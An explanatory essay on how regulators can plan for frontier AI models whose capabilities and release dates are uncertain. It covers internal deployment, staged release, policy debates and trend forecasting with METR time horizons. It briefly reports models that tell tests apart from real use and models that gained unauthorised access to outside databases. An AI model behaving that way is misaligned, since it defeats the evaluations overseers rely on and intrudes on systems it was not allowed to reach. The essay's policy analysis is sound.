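# Planning AI regulation when the capabilities and release dates of future frontier models are uncertain

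## What regulators have to plan for and what they cannot know

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, tests and agreements governments use to try to prevent serious harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Officials have to do much of the work before those models exist. A testing laboratory or reporting system takes months or years to set up, while a leading developer may replace its best model twice in six months. Even developers cannot confidently predict what their next model will be able to do.

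A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time, so which models qualify keeps changing. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a 15 May memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) listed seven, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The list was out of date less than four weeks later, when Anthropic launched two more powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

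*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for giving frontier models their own rules. It argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, both during development and after release, so regulation should cover models that *could* have such capabilities, without waiting for proof that they do.

### From training run to public release

Developers start by collecting and cleaning text, images and other data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. They then "pre-train" the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not yet a usable product. In "post-training", developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer,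 and alternate this work with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Then they add the surrounding software, such as content filters and web access.

Some tests check a model for dangerous abilities, and others are attempts to break its safeguards. Outsiders may take part. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch.

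By that point the developer's own staff may already be using the model in their work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let the model read private code or start training runs. Regulators don't get the information that a public release would generate, such as user complaints and press coverage. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

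The internal stage may become more important. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected developers to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some interviewees thought a company could do both, keeping its strongest model and selling cheaper ones trained on that model's outputs. As one remedy, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a standard disclosure covering each internal model's capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance.

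A developer can also stage a model's release to outsiders, giving it first to selected users and only later to the public. Sexton reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their latest models to chosen organisations because of the models' skill at cyberattack and defence, so that those organisations could patch their software sooner. A developer can also maintain two levels of access at once. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards, as Gangwar notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026), and is open only to authorised organisations.

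A model's abilities can keep changing even after general release, because developers go on fine-tuning it and users find better ways to prompt it. For example, Anderljung and colleagues note that asking a language model to reason step by step significantly improved its performance, with no change to the model. Connecting a model to a calculator or a search engine can have a similar effect.

The order of these stages matters because every safeguard has a lead time, the time between deciding on it and having it in operation. In an invented example, a developer finishes training a model on 1 January, then releases it to staff on 1 February, to selected partners on 1 May and to the public on 1 August. If the regulator waits until the public launch to decide on a safeguard with a six-month lead time, the safeguard starts on the following 1 February, after six months of public use. If the regulator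 decides when training ends, the safeguard starts on 1 July, which is in time for the public but two months late for the partners and five months late for the staff. To cover staff use as well, the regulator would have to decide on the previous 1 August, five months before training ends and quite possibly before it begins.

### Who does the planning

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models, in some cases before launch. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and evaluates models to inform policymakers. As of May 2026, its deeper checks with developers were voluntary, according to Sexton. California divides the work among several agencies under SB 53,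 its frontier AI law. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal use, the Attorney General enforces the law, and the Department of Technology advises on updating the law's definitions.

In 2025, twelve developers published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage risks as their models improve. Developers know far more than the agencies do. California requires them to summarise the risks of internal use every quarter, but Kwon and Casper note that the law does not require the underlying test data and provides no independent way to verify the summaries.

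### Capability, existence and release

Regulators do not know what the next dangerous model will be able to do, when it will exist, or when and to whom its developer will release it. People often combine these three unknowns by asking when the model will "arrive", but a regulator who resolved one would still need to prepare for the others.

Future capabilities are hard to foresee because individual skills can improve suddenly, even though a model's average error on its training task tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data. Anderljung and colleagues cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples. Critics reply that some of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. They may well be right, but this only partly reassures a regulator, since a cyberattack also either works or fails.

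A model's risks remain uncertain even after it is finished. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict real-world risk, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. They could do so only because those safeguards were ready. Preparing for unknown capabilities therefore means having tests and safeguards ready for several dangers, some of which will not appear when expected or at all.

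A model can exist long before the public hears of it. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced Gopher, which performed better on a wide range of tests, in December 2021. Anderljung and colleagues point out that Gopher's documentation suggests DeepMind had developed it by December 2020. For a year, anyone who relied on announcements was wrong about how capable the best models were. Better tests would not have helped an agency that did not know Gopher existed. To find out, the agency would have needed a rule requiring developers to report training runs or internal use, or legal protection for employees who disclosed them.

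Access to a model can change even when the model itself does not. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for every customer (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor, previously known software flaws. On 1 July, Ticong (2026) reported in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* that access was returning. A hospital or bank could not have predicted from capability forecasts that its supplier's model would be unavailable for more than two weeks. To prepare for such interruptions, regulators need to decide who should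 get a model first, who can withdraw it and on what evidence, and what its users will do in the meantime.

The three also affect one another. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because developers use their current models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. An agency that cannot see how a developer uses its current model therefore lacks evidence about what the next one will be able to do and when it will be released.

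### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. A fire insurer, for example, cannot say which houses will burn this year but has a good idea how many will. With uncertainty in Knight's sense, there is no such group because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

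There is no group of similar cases from which to calculate the probability of the first model able to run a damaging cyberattack from start to finish. Experts can still be asked for a probability, and Knight conceded that people put their opinions into that form all the time. But when experts disagree, an agency's decision can depend on which ones it consults. Suppose preparing costs $20 million and being unprepared for a dangerous model costs $100 million, so that preparing pays if the chance of such a model is above 20%. If one expert says 5% and another says 50%, the average is 27.5% and the agency prepares. With three experts at 5% and one at 50%, the average would be about 16% and the agency would wait.

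Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, gave this predicament a fuller definition. For Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

- **How the system works.** Developers used to gain capability mainly by enlarging the initial training. Since early 2025 more of the gains have come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a planner's picture of what drives progress may itself go out of date.
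- **The probabilities.** Whether AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders remains unsettled, for instance.
- **How to value the outcomes.** People who agree on every forecast may still disagree about how much medical or economic benefit to delay for a given reduction in danger.

Some uncertainties about frontier models are easier to estimate. Knight himself observed that even true uncertainties show some regularity once people group them. Anyone can measure the intervals between a company's releases, and researchers have measured rates of progress on several kinds of task. Those figures can support rough probabilities for the near future, but they help much less in predicting which dangerous ability will appear next or how much harm it would do.

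### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Two older ideas about technology explain why planners cannot simply wait until they know more.

The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). In its introduction, Andrew Askland uses privacy as an example: regulations often address a "snapshot" of an information technology that is already moving away from the concepts in the rules. Askland worries that courts, legislatures and agencies, which all work by applying principles to facts, apply them badly when they misunderstand the facts. Some problems end up governed by obsolete rules and others by no rules at all.

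Reports on frontier models go out of date quickly. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, with Fable 5.1 in between. A developer that files quarterly reports can be describing a model it has already replaced.

Even if legislatures could pass laws overnight, they would still face the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, when people can still control it, they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reproduces the original passage. In Collingridge's example, manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Control grows harder partly for political reasons, because people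 and institutions adapt to a technology and acquire an interest in its continuing (*Social Control of Technological Risks*, UCLA Law Review).

Some of the missing knowledge about frontier models comes only from use. Amodei has said that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. Holding a model back therefore preserves control but limits what can be learned about it. Staged release is an attempt to gain some of that knowledge while giving up only part of the control.

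Genus and Stirling complain that many writers cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which was largely about ways around it. Collingridge advised keeping options open, choosing technologies that perform acceptably despite mistakes, and favouring decisions that people can later correct. How correctable a decision about a frontier model is depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on computers under its control, as Anthropic did in June, though this cuts off every customer. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters the developer has published for download, so a regulator can correct a mistake only before the model's release.

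## Choosing whether to act early, wait or prepare

A regulator who follows Collingridge's advice to keep options open must still decide whether to write rules for frontier models now, wait for proof of harm, or use the time to prepare. Writers on AI policy disagree about this partly because they weigh freedom and safety differently. They also disagree about how much warning governments will get and how well anyone can write a rule for a model that does not exist yet.

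### The evidence dilemma

AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too soon may entrench rules that are useless or make matters worse, but one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm it could have prevented.

Part of the trouble for officials is that benchmark scores can miss serious errors. The report describes an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored similarly to more reliable models on benchmarks. Outsiders can also rarely check a developer's findings by repeating the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of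 dollars.

Even if better evidence made the risk clear to everyone, a company that delayed a release for more testing could lose customers to a less careful rival. Regulation would also still lag behind the technology, which is known as the pacing problem.

Some AI risks have stopped being hypothetical in the year since California passed SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they manage risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think this can ease the dilemma of whether to act early or wait, because it produces evidence sooner. If they are right, governments have some influence over how long they must wait for evidence.

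### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, wants people to be free to develop new technology without first getting approval. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he describes two legal defaults, a green light and a red light, with many hybrids in between. A green light requires the government to justify stopping a developer, while a red light requires the developer to justify going ahead. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, he describes the red-light approach as treating algorithms as "guilty until proven innocent". According to a summary of his position in *The high price of regulating AI*, experimentation should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

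Thierer's case rests largely on the benefits that people lose when rules slow a technology down. In testimony to Congress, he blamed over-regulation for decimating Europe's digital technology sector. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI doubt that regulation was the only cause, or even necessarily the main one, but their *Radical Optionality* (2026) offers a stronger example for his case. Regulatory barriers kept nuclear power from being cost-effective, and Winter and Bullock think hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution as a result. Deaths caused by safety rules are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the victims.

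Winter and Bullock also use a nuclear example in their reply to Thierer: hardly anyone thinks private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons. In their view, people who want governments to leave AI alone usually assume, without saying so, that AI will never become as powerful as those weapons. If it did, governments would intervene whatever their philosophy, and an unprepared government would probably do it badly.

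Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats partly addresses this, but a government can use it only if it knows about the threat in time. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. They note that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have been legal and might have done significant harm. To apply the exception, a government would therefore need some way of learning about such models before release.

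Having few rules also did not protect Anthropic from the June 2026 order to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) quotes a post in which Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised the order as an escalation of government intervention. Someone who agrees with them could still conclude that the government should have settled its procedures beforehand.

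### The precautionary principle

Under the strict form of the precautionary principle, governments prohibit anything that might endanger public health or safety until its proponents prove it safe. For frontier AI, this could mean a ban on research, or licences modelled on those for new medicines. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. In *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing.

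The best argument for strict regulation is that if the worst outcome is human extinction, and the harm is in effect infinite, then even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this reasoning but doubt that governments can use it to choose a policy. Authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research, so restrictions in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely. Advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, an enormous benefit to weigh against the risk.

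A defender of precaution can answer that most benefits would still be available after a delay, whereas extinction is irreversible. This answer is good when the delayed benefit is a new consumer product, but poor when it is help against a pandemic, which could spread in the meantime. Winter and Bullock admit that they too rely on a rough rule of thumb, that new technologies have typically benefited society in the long run. This rule also has a weakness, since the historical record cannot include a technology that caused human extinction.

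The cost-benefit form of the precautionary principle is much milder. Regulators may act before they have proof, but they must compare the costs of having a rule with the costs of not having it. The EU endorses this version, and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI invokes it. Winter and Bullock think it may be compatible with their own strategy, depending on how much early regulation costs. But the comparison requires probabilities, and experts disagree about them under deep uncertainty.

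### Anticipatory governance

Supporters of anticipatory governance believe that regulators can foresee roughly where technology is going and have effective rules in place before anyone needs them. This view does not require pessimism about technology. Where the approach works, it is the best outcome because it prevents the harm altogether.

Winter and Bullock object that governments have been terrible at this kind of prediction. Their main example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress's attempt to get ahead of home taping. The Act required digital audio recorders to include a system that limited copying, and it charged royalties on the recorders and on blank media. But it did not cover personal computers, which people then began using to copy music, so it was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. By contrast, they think the US government's hands-off treatment of the early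 internet looks good in hindsight.

Two cases picked in hindsight cannot show that anticipation usually fails, and one of them, the internet, is not a clear example of such failure. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recall that early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They generally oppose restrictions on AI developers, but they concede that government action on cybersecurity could plausibly have reduced the harm.

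The home taping case better supports the narrower point that rules tied to a particular device or technique become outdated. Regulatory systems are also hard to change once companies and officials have organised themselves around them. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that they are making predictions too, such as that advanced AI will have both civilian and military uses. But predicting that an agency will need engineers takes much less foresight than predicting which machine people will use to copy music.

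### Radical optionality

"Radical optionality" is Winter and Bullock's name for preparing to regulate while holding back detailed rules. Governments would start gathering information, hiring staff and creating flexible legal powers now, so that they could respond competently if a serious danger appeared. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that developers will build "transformative" AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
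2. People are profoundly uncertain about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

They oppose writing detailed rules today because of the uncertainty, and they oppose waiting because institutions grow slowly. They do not defend the ten-year possibility, and a reader who rejects it has little reason to accept the rest. The need for oversight is easier to defend. They point out that even the leading proposals for letting private bodies regulate AI companies depend on a capable government office to license and supervise those bodies.

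Winter and Bullock's programme begins with gathering information. Companies would publish what they can without revealing trade secrets and send more sensitive material to an agency in confidence. Independent auditors would later check both. The burden can be very small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. Winter and Bullock would also protect employees who report serious dangers, even when their employer has broken no law.

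Staff are harder to get, because AI companies can pay far more than governments. The UK AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much money as CAISI, its US counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even the UK institute's funding is far too little. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and their organisation, the Institute for Progress, has proposed a staff of 184. Their recommendations address the danger of AI that automates AI research, and they favour measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if that danger never materialises.

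The legal powers would include rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, and definitions that an agency can update without a new law. Winter and Bullock also want governments to help developers protect their models from theft, since a government cannot control the use of a model that a foreign power has stolen. For similar reasons, they opposed a 2025 proposal to bar US states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1. They doubted that Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would soon have replaced the blocked state laws with federal ones.

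Winter and Bullock leave out one obvious tool, broader emergency powers. These would let a government act fastest in a crisis, but it could also turn them against its critics. Winter and Bullock believe this kind of abuse was already happening in the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, where the government appeared to them to be punishing the company for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation.

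The strategy is "radical" because it calls for governments to be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation. Winter and Bullock argue that this is justified because taxpayers would bear the cost and the spending would barely slow innovation.

Critics who distrust regulators reply that an agency with powers will start to find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock would rely on oversight by elected officials, and most of the powers they propose are modest, such as receiving reports and running tests. In a later article, Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise nobody will abuse these powers. He answers those who want much stricter rules by saying that preparation would at least improve on the status quo.

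A more damaging objection is that preparation can become a reason never to act. An agency can always ask for another year of reports, and companies that dislike rules will gladly agree. Winter and Bullock say substantive regulation could become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but Bullock concedes that people may not agree on when that point has come. One reader commented under Bullock's article that deciding when to use the option to regulate is the harder problem.

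The American record gives the objection some force. Winter and Bullock themselves complain that almost everyone supports government testing of models, yet nobody has treated the bills to establish it as having a serious chance of becoming law. A government that cannot pass even the popular parts of the programme is waiting, even if it calls its policy something else. The best remedy Winter and Bullock list is rules that take effect automatically at an agreed point, because governments then have to debate when to act in advance. They present such rules as one promising tool among several, but without something similar, their strategy has no set point at which preparation ends and action begins.

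### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan would put more of the effort into helping society withstand harm. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani set out a wider programme in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They accept that advanced AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will limit the pace of social change more than the technology will. They favour many kinds of defence against AI risks and call resilience the most neglected.

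Kapoor and colleagues take a position between two groups. Some people, including many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, think that capabilities will determine everything, so the critics among them concentrate on slowing progress. Others try to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to making the status quo the goal.

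Slow social change does not protect anyone from misuse, because attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their earlier essay, which responds to the writer Derek Thompson's argument that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government action. They base their own case on how fast capabilities spread, estimating that rivals can match the leading models within months and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind. Restrictions on developers therefore gain little time, and a government that wanted more would have to control open-weight models and eventually ordinary access as well.

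Kapoor and Narayanan would rather focus on protecting likely targets. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders learned to use them to fix their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Governments can also screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not a biological attacker used AI, because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

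This argument is persuasive about where open-weight models are heading, but a few months can matter a great deal to a hospital that has not yet patched its systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, saying that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. Winter and Bullock's programme faces the same obstacle, though it would mainly fund the regulator, while Kapoor and Narayanan would mainly fund the places an attacker might hit.

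### Comparing the expected costs

The choice depends on the probability of danger, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives during the planning period with probability *p*, and all losses are measured in the same unit.

- **Early rules** cost 20 whether or not the capability arrives, and leave harm of 10 if it does. The expected cost is 20 + 10*p*.
- **Waiting** costs nothing at first and leaves harm of 100 if the capability arrives. The expected cost is 100*p*.
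- **Preparing** costs 3 at once. If the capability arrives, the government spends 20 on rules and still suffers harm of 25, because the rules start later. The expected cost is 3 + 45*p*.

Preparing has the lowest expected loss when the probability *p* is between about 0.05 and 0.49. Its expected loss is lower than that of waiting when 55*p* exceeds 3, and lower than that of early rules when 35*p* is below 17.

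All this assumes the warning comes in time. Internal deployment can delay it, and institutions often misjudge rapid growth. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. If a late warning raises the harm after preparing from 25 to 60, the expected cost of preparing becomes 3 + 80*p*, and preparing is the best option only when *p* is between 0.15 and about 0.24.

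| Probability of the capability | Early rules | Waiting | Preparing, timely warning | Preparing, late warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20.2 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.10 | 21 | 10 | 7.5 | 11 |
| 0.20 | 22 | 20 | 12 | 19 |
| 0.30 | 23 | 30 | 16.5 | 27 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 60 | 30 | 51 |

If the warning is timely, preparing is also a good choice when experts disagree about the probability. If one expert puts it at 0.05 and another at 0.5, the expected cost of preparing is at most half a unit above that of the best choice on either estimate, a difference planners call regret. A government that waited because it believed the lower estimate would face an expected cost of 50 if the higher one were right, twice that of early rules.

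Early rules can also address the wrong danger, as the Audio Home Recording Act showed. Suppose there is an even chance that they do, and that the full harm of 100 then remains. The expected cost of early rules rises to 20 + 55*p*, and preparing has a lower expected cost at every probability if the warning is timely.

Preparing but never acting has an expected loss of 3 + 100*p*, which is always worse than waiting. With a timely warning, preparing does not have the lowest expected loss at any value of *p* unless the government is willing to act at least about a quarter of the time.

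Winter and Bullock claim that preparation would be worth the money even with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. In this example, a 5% chance of saving 55 gives an expected saving of 2.75, just below the cost of 3. Their claim requires much larger stakes, which follow from their first assumption. Spending on resilience would reduce the harm under all three policies, especially where the warning came late or the rules missed their target.

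Whether a government should act early, wait or prepare depends on how likely the danger is, how early it will see the danger coming, how precisely it can target a rule, and whether it will act when the time comes. These factors differ between dangers, so it can choose a different approach for each. It might write rules now for cyberattacks, where models have already exploited real flaws, and prepare for automated AI research, where the size of the danger is less clear. The case for acting early is strongest before open-weight models are released, because they cannot be recalled if a danger is discovered afterwards.

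## Estimating what coming models will do and when

Regulators can judge how likely a dangerous capability is to arrive during the planning period by extending a trend, modeling the computing power developers will have, asking experts, or checking what forecasters are betting. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of these methods for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the same methods apply to narrower dangers.

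Forecasters often disagree because they are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the dates when widely used products include it and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. A safety regulator mainly needs to know the first date, because a model can do damage before many people use it.

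### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to measure something repeatedly, fit a line and extend it. The best-known example for frontier models uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025).

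METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), citing METR, reports that the 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, an increase of about 180-fold in 23 months. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time.

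- **Number of doublings:** log₂(180) ≈ 7.49
- **Doubling time:** 23 ÷ 7.49 ≈ 3.07 months
- **Growth over a two-year rulemaking:** 2^(24 ÷ 3.07) ≈ 226 times

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which would multiply it by only 11 in two years. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's January 2026 revision using a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that revision, describes recent growth as about tenfold a year. The table applies each rate to an agency that starts drafting a rule in February 2026, when the horizon is 12 hours, and finishes two years later. It counts a working week as 40 hours.

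| Rate of growth | Doubling time | Two-year multiple | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to February 2026 | 3.1 months | 226 | 2,700 hours (68 working weeks) |
| Tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 100 | 1,200 hours (30 working weeks) |
| METR's estimate since 2023 | 4.3 months | 48 | 575 hours (14 working weeks) |
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 11 | 130 hours (3 working weeks) |

The fastest rate is calculated from only two measurements, so it depends heavily on which models the forecaster picks. The 12-hour figure is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on the same day, at six and a half hours. Using that as the endpoint gives a doubling time of 3.5 months and lowers the two-year multiple from 226 to about 119.

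At these rates, the horizon would reach 40 hours, a full working week, in July 2026 at the fastest rate, about September 2026 at METR's estimate of the rate since 2023, and February 2027 at the oldest rate. The first two dates have passed, but METR's task suite can't be used to check those predictions because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR added that warning in May 2026, along with an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview. It had not published horizons for several other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In the title of a newer update, METR describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

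### What the time horizon leaves out

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take people, not how long the model can work unsupervised. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, so the tasks resemble work for a freelancer more than for an employee who knows the code.

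The measure also covers a narrow range of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it is more informative about cyberattacks than about biological weapons or persuasion. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas real work is often messier. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

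A model's time horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. At 80% reliability, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. A hospital would care more about that figure, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a 50% success rate, or much less. Repeated attempts do not always help, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

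A small change in what researchers measure can change the trend. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled only about once a year since 2019. A regulator worried about models that reason without leaving a written trace should use this slower trend.

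Extrapolating a trend does not show when it will end. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers, and they cannot keep increasing it at the same rate once it takes up a large share of their computing budget.

### Scaling laws and compute models

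Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. The usual measure of performance is *loss*, the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. In a typical scaling law, each doubling of computing power cuts the avoidable loss by the same fraction.

In an invented example, avoidable loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, avoidable loss falls by about 8% in the first year and 15% over two years. The assumed growth is realistic, since Sarma and colleagues report that training computation for frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Training computation is one of the easier things to forecast because planners can check it against chip orders and data centre construction.

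Predicting a particular ability from loss is much harder. Jared Kaplan, who led early research on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after its initial training (pretraining). But he also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss does not reflect what a developer adds later through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, so a regulator who tracked only loss would have missed most of the difference.

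Compute models estimate when AGI will arrive from the computing power available for training. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model compared that computing power with estimates of what the human brain uses, and gave a median date of around 2050. Later analysts put newer data into the same kind of model and got about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, so a modest change in one assumption can move the date by decades. Nobody has shown that matching the brain's computation would produce AGI.

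Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Under this model, AI may go from helping researchers slightly to being able to replace them in only a few years. That result depends on how readily AI can substitute for researchers, which nobody knows well either. Sarma and colleagues value such models because forecasters have to state their assumptions to use them, but note that independent researchers have not systematically tested either model.

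### Surveys, panels and prediction markets

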